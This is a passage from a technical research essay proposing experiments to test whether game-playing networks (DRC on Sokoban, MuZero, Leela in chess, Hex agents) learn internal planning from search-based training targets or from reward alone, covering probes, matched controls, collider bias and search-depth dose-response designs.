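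Reward training also teaches DRC to predict its return. If the visit-count network learned this prediction too, it would be training partly on reward, so the networks trained on search targets should learn from action labels alone. Another copy could train on both visit counts and returns, which is closer to how Leela was trained.

**Agent's actions.** In this arm, a reward-only DRC(3,3) provides the labels, so the student has a teacher but no external search contributes to its training. This control is needed because the visit-count network differs from the reward-only network in having both a teacher and a search behind the teacher's labels. A label for every position is a much richer signal than reward, wherever the label comes from. Comparing this student with the visit-count network shows what the search adds beyond the effect of having a teacher.

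One complication is that the teacher itself plans, so its labels, like visit counts, reflect the results of look-ahead. A second teacher with little capacity to plan would help, and Guez and colleagues have already built a candidate. They trained a DRC(1,1) with its memory reset at every step to select their medium-difficulty levels, and it still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. If a DRC(3,3) developed plans while imitating this agent, it would not have needed a planner as its teacher. Researchers would first have to probe the DRC(1,1) for plans, since networks without memory can hold them too.

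Students may also copy their teacher's habits. A trained DRC sometimes walks in a loop before its first push, apparently to gain time. A student could walk the same loop just because its labels included it, so looping would not be evidence of planning in this arm.

The training labels can come from a solver's solutions. For levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board, an optimal solver can find the shortest solution, which Fast-Forward does not guarantee. Labels from an optimal solver contain no mistakes, whereas MCTS and the trained agent sometimes fail.

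The shortest solution does not always earn the most discounted reward. With Guez and colleagues' discount factor of 0.97, an agent gains about 0.23 points by putting its first box on a target at step 5 instead of step 15, but loses only about 0.20 by finishing a 40-step level two steps later. A reward-trained agent may therefore learn a slightly longer solution, and a difference between these two arms could come from their different goals. Using the agent's own rewards and discount in the visit-count arm's MCTS can avoid this problem.

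**Untrained network.** Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the raw board. An untrained DRC is a stricter baseline, because even random filters mix information from neighbouring squares. The probes' labels depend on what an agent does later, and an untrained agent moves almost at random. Researchers should therefore record episodes played by each trained network, show the same episodes to the untrained one, and use both sets of activations to predict the trained network's behaviour.

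### Feedforward networks and a mirror case in chess

The design of DRC may favour planning regardless of the training signal. Repeating every arm with a feedforward network would show whether the effect of the training signal depends on recurrence. The ResNet in Guez and colleagues' study had 52.6 million parameters, against about 2 million in their DRC(3,3), so it is a poor match. Their plain convolutional network is a better choice because it had 2.1 million and still solved most levels. A larger ResNet could test whether the smaller network is too small to plan.

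Feedforward networks also need a different test procedure. A network without memory that always plays its most likely action will repeat the same loop forever once it returns to an earlier position. Groshev and colleagues found that their network failed most often in this way. Sampling actions from the policy lets the network escape the loop, but then every arm of the experiment should use sampling. These networks also cannot benefit from standing still at the start, so researchers would need other measures of planning.

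In chess, the missing case is a network with Leela's design that trains by self-play without search. It would start from random parameters, choose every move directly from its policy, and learn only from the results of its games. A matched network, with the same layers and number of parameters, would train on visit counts from search. If the first network instead started from parameters already trained on search, as in the Hex comparison, the same objection would apply.

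The reward-only network also has to train on games it plays itself, not on Leela's recorded games. A search chose the moves in Leela's games, so a network trained on them would learn from positions that the search had selected.

A network that plays only its latest copy may learn to exploit that copy's weaknesses, so it should play a varied pool of earlier versions. It might still remain far weaker than Leela, because it has only one result per game to learn from. In that case, not finding look-ahead would be little evidence about the effect of its training, because a weak player may lack look-ahead however it learned.

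Before attempting this comparison in chess, researchers could train small transformers from random parameters on Hex, some on visit counts and others on results alone. Hex is a two-player game like chess, but its games are short, with at most 81 moves on a 9-by-9 board, and quick to simulate.

### Matching positions, labels and computation

A reward-trained network learns from positions its own play leads to, including many hopeless ones early in training. A solver's solutions contain no mistakes, so a network that trains only on them never learns what to do after making one. If the two networks planned differently, the cause could be the positions they trained on instead of the labels.

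One way to give every network the same training positions is to record each position that the reward-only network reaches during training and have each teacher label it. The taught networks then train on these positions in their original order, but they never learn from the results of their own moves. Alternatively, each taught network can play while its teacher labels the positions it reaches, as Anthony and colleagues did. Every network then learns from its own play, but the training positions diverge as the networks do. Running both versions would show whether the findings depend on this choice.

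The recordings must keep stretches of play intact because DRC carries its memory from move to move. Guez and colleagues trained it on stretches of 20 steps. Some recorded positions will be unsolvable, so the solver can't label them. The simplest solution is to show those positions to every taught network but leave them out of the training loss in all three arms.

It is easy to give the networks equal numbers of labels if each position counts once. In earlier work, most of DRC's gain from extra thinking time had appeared by 70 million steps. A run of that length would take about 109,000 updates, since each update in the original setup used 32 stretches of 20 steps, or 640 positions. Imitation can reuse its data many times, so the taught networks should make only one pass through theirs.

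Labels can still differ in how much information they hold, since visit shares rank all the actions while a solver's solution gives only one. The 50-point difference in Hex shows that the amount of information can matter even when the labels come from the same search. Extra copies of the visit-count and agent-taught networks should therefore train on only the teacher's most likely action, so that they are directly comparable with the solver-taught network.

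Equal computation is harder to define because only the networks trained on search targets need positions labelled by simulation. Labelling 70 million positions with 2,000 simulations each takes 140 billion simulations, roughly four times the search used to produce the MCTSnets training data. Researchers could reduce this computation by labelling a random tenth of the positions, as long as every network trained on search targets used the same tenth.

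It is better to match the networks on the number of training updates, because the aim is to learn how each training signal contributes to look-ahead. The compute used for search should be reported separately, since counting it toward the visit-count arm's training budget would test which method needs less compute. The reward-only runs should also continue well beyond the others, to a billion steps or more. If plans appeared in them only after ten times as many updates, that would show that reward is sufficient to produce plans but takes longer.

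Guez and colleagues tuned DRC's settings for reward training on Sokoban, and a learning rate that suits the policy gradient may be wrong for imitation. Researchers should therefore tune each arm separately, with the same number of trial runs, and choose the settings by playing strength. Choosing them by how clearly the network plans would partly select for the result the experiment is meant to test.

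### How many networks to train

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their account of how routes grow inside DRC on five networks in all, and five per arm is a sensible minimum here too. There are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, so the probability that all five networks in either arm score higher on a planning measure than all five in the other by chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%. With three networks per arm, the equivalent probability is 10%.

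Five networks are less informative when none shows signs of planning. If a proportion $q$ of networks trained in a certain way develop plans, the probability that five in a row do not is $(1-q)^5$, which is above 5% for any $q$ below about 45%. With ten networks, that limit falls to about 26%. Supporting the claim that reward training *never* produces plans in a given design would therefore take many more runs than supporting the claim that it can.

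Starting each set of arms from the same random parameters would remove one source of variation. Five students of one reward-only agent might all learn the same quirk from it, so each student should have a different teacher, and the searches should use different value networks. With five networks for each combination of four trained arms and two architectures, the basic experiment needs 40 training runs, plus those for the teachers and the extra copies.

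### Why equal strength can mislead

Selecting networks that play equally well also selects them by how much they plan, because planning is one of the causes of strength. But without this matching, a stronger network might show more planning merely because it has learned more of everything.

As a simplification, suppose that the share of levels a network solves, $S$, is the sum of a share $H$ that it solves by pattern recognition and a share $P$ that it can solve only by planning:

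$$S = H + P$$

If a reward-only network $R$ and a visit-count network $T$ have the same strength, then

$$P_R - P_T = H_T - H_R$$

The network that has learned fewer patterns must plan more. The comparison would therefore show a difference in planning even if the two kinds of training differed only in how well they taught patterns. The table gives an invented example.

| Network | Solved by patterns | Solved only by planning | Total |
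|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, end of training | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Visit counts, end of training | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| Visit counts, earlier copy | 68% | 12% | 80% |

The two networks plan equally well at the end of training. To match them in strength, a researcher might replace the finished visit-count network with the earlier copy, which solves 80% of levels. The reward-only network would then seem to plan much more, and the researcher might conclude that search targets discourage planning.

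Choosing among finished runs creates a similar problem. Suppose that the reward-only runs solve between 74% and 84% of levels, and that only the best of them solves as many as a visit-count run. That run may be the best because it happened to develop unusually good plans, so it would exaggerate what reward training normally produces. Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when researchers select cases by a variable that both quantities under study influence.

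Ignoring the networks' strength also causes problems, because a network that already solves 98% of levels can gain at most two percentage points from extra thinking time, however well it plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the gain also depends on how hard the levels are, so a researcher who tested two networks only once, at the end of training, could get opposite answers from different sets of levels.

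It is better to follow every network through training, as Bush and colleagues did with the saved copies of their agent. In the matched experiment, researchers could measure planning and strength in each copy and plot planning against strength, with one curve per run. This includes every run and makes it easy to distinguish a gap that appears at only one level of strength from one that persists at every level.

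These curves still compare networks of equal strength, so the equation above applies at every point. A second plot, with training steps on the horizontal axis, helps separate the explanations. In the invented example, the visit-count curve would lie below the reward-only curve on the first plot, but the two would end at the same height on the second. Together, the plots would show that the visit-count network had learned to plan as well as the reward-only network and had also learned more patterns.

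The choice of test levels can introduce the same bias. Guez and colleagues built their hard set from levels that a reward-trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts. New networks with the same design and training will probably share some of its weaknesses, so the hard set would put the reward-only arm at a disadvantage. Fresh levels, sorted by the length of their shortest solution, would be fairer. In chess, the test set would favor networks similar to Leela, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves. A comparison with a reward-only chess network would need puzzles selected without using either network.

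## Agents that search with a learned model

In the matched experiment, the search stays outside the network and uses the real rules of the game. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, instead searches with a model of the game that it has learned. Its policy network learns from search targets, as Leela's does, but it shares most of its parameters with a model that learns to predict several steps ahead.

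### Search in hidden states

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator that knows the rules. The simulator works out the position after each move, lists the legal moves and stops at the end of the game. MuZero replaces it with a neural network, which Schrittwieser and colleagues divide into three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

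The encoder $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ has two outputs, or heads, which are the policy $\mathbf{p}$ and the value $v$. The index $k$ is the number of imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the hidden state after three imagined actions.

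The search is MCTS with hidden states in place of positions. The encoder runs once, at the root. Each simulation then walks down the tree, applies $g$ once to add a new node and applies $f$ once to evaluate it. The program rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give illegal moves a low probability. It can also search past the end of the game.

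For training, MuZero picks a moment $t$ from a recorded game, encodes it and applies $g$ to the next $K = 5$ actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors at every step:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_{t+k}$ is the search target from $k$ steps later, $u_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received, and $z_{t+k}$ is the value target. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, it combines the next ten rewards with the search's estimate of what follows.

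Suppose a Sokoban agent pushes a box to the right and then steps up. At $k = 2$, the network has received only the two actions and the board from before the push, but it must predict how the search divided its visits two steps later. No term in the loss compares the hidden state $s^2$ with the real board. The dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect them, such as a corner that no route uses.

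MuZero's loss partly links a search target to the moves that justified it, which AlphaZero's training does not do. From a single encoding, the network has to match the search's results for six successive positions. Those positions all come from the line that the agent went on to play, so the network still never trains on the search tree itself.

### Three places where planning could happen

MuZero's external search is planning by any definition. The dynamics function could also look ahead, because predicting the value after a push may require working out what the push makes possible. There is a hint of this in Go, where MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero even though its network used fewer blocks of layers per node (16 rather than 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function may deepen the network's analysis of the position.

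The third place is the policy network with the search switched off. It consists of the encoder and the policy head, $f(h(o))$, and chooses an action in one pass without running $g$. It played Atari games well, which Schrittwieser and colleagues take as a sign that it had internalised the benefits of search. In Go, searching still made play much stronger at the end of training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that switching the search off lowered performance by about 7 percentage points across a range of games and control tasks.

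MuZero is a useful case because researchers can read a plan from the policy network, compare it with the line the external search selected in the same position, and switch the search off to see what the network does alone.

The shared encoder also makes its results hard to interpret. Errors from all five imagined steps pass back through $g$ and adjust $h$. The search favoured most of the recorded actions, so an encoder that already stored the likely next moves would make the later predictions easier. If a probe found those moves in the encoder, the cause could be the search target for the present move or the training to predict later steps. Leela's training had no such multi-step loss.

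### How far the learned model can be trusted

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the model's accuracy by comparing the total reward it predicted for a sequence of actions with the real total. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The error was close to zero for short sequences of the agent's own actions, but it grew with each further step, even within the number of steps the model was trained to predict.

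The model was less accurate about behaviour that differed from the agent's own. He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and found that the model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much a search can improve the policy, because the model may undervalue a better sequence of actions when the search tries it.

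He and colleagues then removed the policy's influence on the search by giving every action the same prior, and replaced the value output with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, though much worse than with a perfect simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. The policy normally keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well, which would explain much of the poor performance. Breakout is weaker evidence for this explanation, since removing the policy's guidance there did not reduce performance more with the learned model than with the perfect simulator.

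Because the learned model helps search so little when the search moves away from familiar actions, He and colleagues speculate that the model's main benefit is a richer internal representation for the policy and value outputs. If they are right, the multi-step loss changes what the policy network computes even when the agent doesn't search.

The learned model is more reliable in board games. In Go, MuZero's search did as well as a search with the real rules, even with a hundred times the thinking time used in training. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turned hidden states back into pictures of the game. Errors accumulated over the imagined steps in all five games, but more slowly in the two board games.

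In Go, the average of 15 or 30 successive value estimates was much more accurate than a single estimate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. MCTS relies on such averages. Guei and colleagues also found impossible positions in the Gomoku search trees, including some in which White kept playing after Black had won. The predicted result stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so these nodes did little harm. But averaging has limits. Larger searches kept improving play in both board games, while in Breakout and Ms. Pacman play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

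Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, so the hidden states learned to keep enough information to redraw the game. MuZero's standard loss has no term for redrawing the game, so the decoded pictures don't show that an ordinary MuZero stores the board.

MuZero's training loss has no term that makes imagined states resemble encoded ones. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plotted the hidden states that the encoder produced along a real episode and those that the dynamics function produced from the first state and the same actions. The two paths should have coincided, but they lay in completely different regions. A probe trained on encoded states may therefore fail on imagined ones, and its failure would not prove that the information was missing.

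### Predicting an agent's next five actions

If an agent plans, its plan should help an observer predict what it will do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on four kinds of Sokoban agent: MuZero, Thinker, DRC(3,3) and IMPALA. Their IMPALA agent, which they class as non-planning, is a convolutional network without memory, trained on reward alone.

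*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that takes 19 steps inside a learned model before each real action, choosing which actions to try and when to return to the present position. The agent learns this search procedure from the reward that its real actions earn, although its designers supplied some of the bookkeeping, such as visit counts and average returns. Trained agents learned to abandon a line of search on reaching an irreversible state, which MCTS does not do.

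For the prediction test, the researchers trained each agent for 25 million steps and recorded 50,000 steps of its play. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to name the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One version of the predictor received just the current board and action. The other also received the agent's "inner state", which differed between agents:

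| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The line that its search visited most | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | Every line it tried in its model, with summary statistics | A gain similar to MuZero's |
| DRC | Its memory at every tick | A moderate gain |
| IMPALA | The output of its last convolutional layer | A moderate gain |

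The 87% is not evidence of planning inside MuZero's network, because the predictor received a list of actions from the external search, and MuZero usually follows that list. MuZero runs a new search at every step and sometimes changes course, which is one reason the figure is below 100%. The comparison with DRC is also uneven, because the predictor had to decode DRC's plan from raw activations. The MuZero tested was also not standard. All the agents that searched used Thinker's type of model, which, unlike standard MuZero's, learns to predict the board.

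Chung, Niekum and Krueger give two possible explanations for the DRC result. DRC's memory may contain a plan, or it may describe the present board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. IMPALA's moderate gain makes the second explanation plausible, because an agent with no plan could produce a gain like that. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Later probes and interventions by Bush and colleagues support the first for DRC, but the second may still account for part of the gain.

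The researchers also predicted DRC's and IMPALA's actions by running each agent forward inside an accurate learned model. This worked better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans. An agent can therefore be highly predictable without planning.

### DRC against MuZero at Sokoban

DRC's lead over MuZero, which Bush and colleagues noted, is large in the *Thinker* study's figures for the share of levels solved by two points in training:

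| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, repeated by the *Thinker* team | 68% | 92% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

DRC learned far faster, but the MuZero figures come from early in the runs by Hamrick and colleagues, whose agent solved 97% of levels by the end. DRC reached 99% after a billion steps. The agents therefore differ mainly in how fast they learned, which is weak evidence about whether planning works better inside a network or outside it.

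MuZero's training loss may explain some of its slow start. An agent that solves almost no levels gets few rewards, and its values and search targets contain little information, so the dynamics function has little to learn from. *Thinker* tested a model like MuZero's in its own agent and found that it learned much less well than one that also predicted the board. The better model had a different structure too, but predicting the board also made a difference on its own. DRC can start to improve without an accurate model.

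### Probing the policy network with the search off

The three experiments below are proposals that no published study appears to have run. The simplest is to train MuZero on Sokoban, switch off the search and look for plans in the policy network. Bush and colleagues' probes for individual squares would suit this if the encoder keeps separate activations for each square of the board.

The labels for these probes should come from episodes that the policy network plays alone. In ordinary play, the search sometimes selects an action other than the network's top choice, so a probe could score badly even if it decoded the network's plan correctly. An untrained network would provide the baseline, as in the matched experiment.

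If changing the plan in the encoder changes the agent's route, the policy network looks ahead without the external search. If the probes find no plan and the network still solves most levels, the absorbed-answers account becomes more likely for this network, though the probes might have been trained to detect the wrong kind of plan.

A third possible result, specific to MuZero, is that the probes find a plan that has no effect on the policy network's choice. The encoder may then be storing future moves for the dynamics function $g$. To check this, researchers could alter the stored plan, apply $g$ several times and see whether the policies predicted for later steps change.

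### Cutting the shared encoder

If a plan does steer the policy network, either the search targets or the multi-step loss could have produced it. The second experiment separates these causes by giving the policy its own encoder, trained only on the policy and value targets for the current position. The dynamics function and the search use a separate encoder of the same design and size.

An agent rebuilt in this way would play different games and so produce different targets. A cleaner design lets an ordinary MuZero play and trains the separate policy network alongside it on the same stored positions. Blocking the error signal between $g$ and a shared encoder would be easier, but the model would then work from an encoding that was never adjusted for it, which might worsen its searches and therefore the search targets.

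If the separate network forms plans as clear and effective as ordinary MuZero's, the policy network does not need the multi-step loss to develop them. If its plans are weaker or missing, the loss contributed to MuZero's plans, which would then be poor evidence about Leela.

### Adding the model loss to both kinds of training

The experiment that cuts the encoder tests only networks that learn from search targets. The third experiment uses four copies of one policy network. Two learn from search targets and two from reward, and one network in each pair also trains with a dynamics function and the multi-step loss. No network runs a search when it plays. The search that produces the targets should use the real rules of Sokoban, because a search with the learned model would change as that model improved.

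In the multi-step loss, the reward-trained network's value targets must come from its own returns, because MuZero's usual targets include the search's estimates. The loss for the network trained on search targets also includes search targets from later positions. Training an extra copy of that network to predict only rewards and values at the later steps would show whether those additional targets matter.

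Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a loosely related experiment on Ms. Pacman. They replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, removed the search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The resulting agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But the change removed the search targets, the multi-step loss and the search during play together, and the researchers compared only scores.

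| Networks that form plans | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only the two trained on search targets | Search targets produce the plans, as the search-dependent account predicts |
| Only the two with the multi-step loss | Practice at predicting later steps produces the plans, with or without a search |
| Only the one with both | Neither is enough alone in this design |
| All except the one trained on reward alone | Either addition is enough |
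| All four | Reward is enough, as the any-signal account predicts |
| None | The network is too small to plan, or patterns are enough for these levels |

All four networks may learn to plan in Sokoban, since the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on reward alone already represented the directions in which boxes would move. They did not test whether changing this information changed the ResNet's moves. If it does, a deep enough encoder can learn to plan in Sokoban without either addition, and the experiment would have to measure how early the plans appear and how far ahead they reach.

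## Varying the search behind the targets

Researchers could also keep the search that computes the training labels but vary its depth or budget, then measure how far ahead the trained network looks when it plays without search. Pharmacologists similarly test a drug at several doses, because if the drug causes an effect, the size of the effect should change with the dose. If the look-ahead comes from the search, a network trained on labels from one-move searches should look less far ahead than one trained on labels from five-move searches.

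If networks look further ahead when trained on targets from deeper searches, that is stronger evidence of copying than a difference between one network trained with search and one trained without. Those two networks may differ in many ways, but most of the differences wouldn't make look-ahead increase with search depth. Playing strength might, because deeper searches usually give better labels.

Researchers have already varied the search behind several agents, but they measured only how well the agents played.

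### MuZero with less search

MuZero uses search to compute policy targets and to choose moves, both in its training games and in tests. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes, and tested them on Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, three video games and three simulated control tasks. Versions without full search for the policy targets used a one-step search instead, and those without search for choosing moves sampled them from the policy network.

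| Version | Search for targets | Moves in training | Moves in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | Full | Full search | Full search | 100% |

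On this scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the complete MuZero scores 100%. Deeper targets and search-chosen training moves each added about 20 points, and using both (Learn+Data) added about 44. Searching during tests mattered less in most tasks, but not in Go, where Learn+Data won 40% of its games against a strong amateur program and the complete MuZero won 72%.

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the medians don't show. In Hero and Minipacman, two of the video games, the Data version did slightly better than the complete MuZero. In Sokoban, the Data version scored 0 and the Learn version scored 69.4%, so good training positions did not help there when the targets came from a one-step search. The gap was smaller in Go, where the Data version scored 34.5% and the Learn version 48.8%.

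In a second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to one, two, three or five steps, or left its depth unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. The agents used these searches throughout training but not in the final tests. Deeper search made little difference in most tasks, and it made the policy network worse in Minipacman. It helped in Sokoban and Go, though two steps were enough for reasonable performance in both.

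They also simplified the search by replacing the usual selection rule below the first move with moves drawn from the policy network, which had no detectable effect outside Go. The number of simulations mattered more. Extra simulations helped in every task up to a point, but too many made performance worse in several. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were sometimes enough to learn well.

The two-step result is the most interesting for studying copying. A Sokoban solution takes dozens of steps, and DRC's plans can reach 50 steps ahead. If a policy network trained on two-step searches contained plans that long, it could not have copied them from the search tree. Hamrick and colleagues measured reward and did not look for plans inside their networks, so nobody knows whether such a network would contain them.

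Even then, the agent could learn more about the future than the search depth suggests. In Sokoban, the value targets included the rewards from ten real steps, and the policy network shared its encoder with a model trained to predict five steps ahead. The dynamics function was a DRC(3,1), a close relative of the network in which researchers have found planning, so a single imagined step might include some look-ahead.

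Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real rules of the game. In Sokoban, five simulations tried each of the five actions once, and choosing the best of them worked far worse than following the policy network without search. The likely reason is that the value network had seldom trained on positions that follow unlikely actions, so its estimates for them were poor. The experiment changed the search only at test time, and no agent trained on targets from breadth-first search. But a search that tries every action could produce bad training targets for the same reason.

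### From search targets to reward training by degrees

A one-step search looks up the reward for an action and adds the estimated value of the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. An agent can also learn $Q(s,a)$ without a model, as in Q-learning, and Hamrick and colleagues point out that their one-step targets could come from such methods. A network trained on reward and one trained on one-step searches can therefore have nearly the same targets.

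For deeper searches, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives a formula for the policy that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate after $N$ simulations:

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}}\left[\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\mathbf{y})\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is a candidate policy, $\mathbf{q}$ holds the value that the search found for each action, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The KL term is the penalty for straying from the network's prior $\pi_\theta$. The solution is

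$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. AlphaZero's selection rule sends each simulation to the action whose extra visit would increase the bracketed quantity fastest, which is why the visit shares move towards this policy.

A larger simulation budget reduces $\lambda_N$. With five actions and $c = 1.25$, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.21 after 25 simulations and 0.028 after 2,000. The target then depends more on the values and less on the network's prior policy, even if the extra simulations leave the values unchanged.

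MPO, a model-free method that trains on reward, uses the same kind of objective but learns its action values from experience instead of getting them from a search. If the policy takes a single gradient step towards the solution instead of adopting it, the result is a regularised policy gradient. These methods form a continuum, from agents that learn about the consequences of an action only from experience to agents that calculate more of those consequences before relying on a learned value.

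Some agents lie between the two ends. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined a regularised policy update with learning a model. Its agent matched MuZero on Atari without deep search and chose its moves with the policy network alone. Atari scores provide little evidence about planning, but these show that an agent can replace deep search with other training and play equally well.

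Another intermediate method uses reward training inside the search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) used a copy of the policy network to simulate games of Hex from the current position. After each simulation, it updated the copy with a policy gradient step based on the value network's estimate of the final position. The search built no tree, but it chose each simulation's first move by AlphaZero's rule and used the visit shares of these moves as training targets.

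They ran expert iteration with policy gradient search, ordinary MCTS, and plain Monte Carlo search, which also plays out simulated games but never adapts the policy it draws moves from. When tested without search, the networks trained on MCTS were the strongest, followed by those trained on policy gradient search and then plain Monte Carlo search. The differences grew during training because better networks guided better searches. The agent trained with policy gradient search also beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273, while the agent trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost to it by 540 to 108.

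Better searches thus produced stronger policy networks, although a poorly chosen learning rate weakened policy gradient search. Anthony and colleagues measured only the networks' strength, so it is unknown whether the networks also planned differently. Probing them could be useful because policy gradient search has no tree. If its networks contained the same plans as those trained on MCTS, the tree could not be essential to those plans.

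### Teachers that search one, three and five moves ahead

Suppose White can choose between two moves. Move A offers a knight that Black must take, and it forces checkmate on the fifth move, counting both players' turns. Move B only wins a pawn.

Three teachers examine every line up to a limit of one, three or five moves. A line that ends in checkmate for White scores 1. For any other line, the teacher uses a value network on the last position. This value network only counts pieces, and gives 0 for equality, 0.2 for an extra pawn and −0.5 for a missing knight. Each teacher turns its values into a target with the rule that Hamrick and colleagues used when they varied the budget:

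$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_\theta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}$$

With equal priors and $\tau = 0.2$, the targets are as follows. The last two columns use a different value network, trained on game results.

| Teacher's limit | Value of A, counting pieces | Target for A | Value of A, learned from results | Target for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 0 | 27% | 0.6 | 88% |
| Three moves | −0.5 | 3% | 0.8 | 95% |
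| Five moves | 1 | 98% | 1 | 98% |

The value of B is 0.2 throughout. When the value network counts pieces, only the five-move teacher recommends the winning move. The three-move teacher's target is worse than the one-move teacher's, because its search reaches the loss of the knight but not the checkmate. A deeper search therefore doesn't always give a better label, and an experiment with only two depths might use a pair in which the deeper search gives the worse label.

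### Leakage through the value network

With the value network trained on game results, the three targets are almost the same. In earlier games, White usually went on to give checkmate from the position after move A. Training counts each win from that position as +1 and each loss as −1, so if White won 80% of the games and lost the rest, the network learns a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The one-move teacher uses this value and recommends A, although its search stops four moves before the checkmate.

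The experiment would then vary the search depth but not how much the labels reveal about the future. All three students might show the same look-ahead, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that search doesn't matter.

The same problem arises outside chess. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that plans within a limited set of states with one that only picks the best single step. Given exact values at the edge of the set, planning does at least as well. But when play can leave the set and return, both agents can account for what happens outside it only through the value function. A shallower search relies on the value function to account for more of the future.

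Even without game results in the training, information about later moves still reaches the one-move teacher if the value network keeps learning from the searches. Suppose the network starts by counting pieces and, after each round, learns the values that the one-move searches found. In the first round, the search finds the checkmate from the position just before it, and the network learns that this position is won. In the next round, the search from one move earlier finds that won position, and so on. After four rounds, the position after move A has a value of 1 and the one-move teacher recommends A, while the three-move teacher needs only one round to do so.

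Freezing the value network prevents this if the network has no distant information at that point. A small fixed value network with no signs of planning was enough for the matched experiment, but it isn't enough here, because a network can learn from game results that a certain pattern tends to win without looking ahead, and its values would still leak information about the checkmate. The frozen network should instead estimate something immediate, such as the pieces on the board or the number of boxes already on targets.

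The prior should also be fixed, for example by giving every move the same probability. As in the matched experiment, the student should train only on the policy labels, because a value output trained on game results would add the distant information directly to the layers it shares with the policy.

A less strict design could give every teacher the same frozen value network, trained on game results. The teachers would be stronger and would share the same information about play beyond the search depth, so any difference between their students would have to come from the search. But the differences would probably be small, as in the last column of the table, and the labels from a five-move search would no longer depend on only five moves.

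### A dose-response experiment in Sokoban

One experiment, which no published study appears to have run, would train copies of DRC(3,3) on Sokoban labels from teachers that search one, three or five pushes ahead. Counting pushes is better than counting steps because much of a Sokoban solution is walking. Each teacher finds the best sequence of pushes within its limit, treating any later reward as zero. The label is the first step of the walk to the first push.

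With four boxes, there are at most 16 possible pushes at each step, so the teacher can examine every five-push sequence. There are at most about a million of these, and usually far fewer. The teacher's values come from exact rules, so it avoids the errors that ruined breadth-first search in MuZero. If several pushes are equally good, the label divides the probability among them. Ties will be common for the one-push teacher, which has no reason to prefer one push over another unless a box is next to a target. The levels should be small enough for the five-push teacher to finish at least some of them.

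Even if the students look further ahead as the limit rises, the search might not be the cause. Training on labels that depend on five pushes favors working out five pushes, whatever method produced the labels. Each student therefore needs a reward-trained partner whose return includes only the rewards from its next one, three or five pushes. The partner's value output should predict only that return. If look-ahead increases equally in the partners, the cause is how far ahead the training signal reaches. A larger or earlier increase in the students would suggest that the search, or its clearer labels, also contributes.

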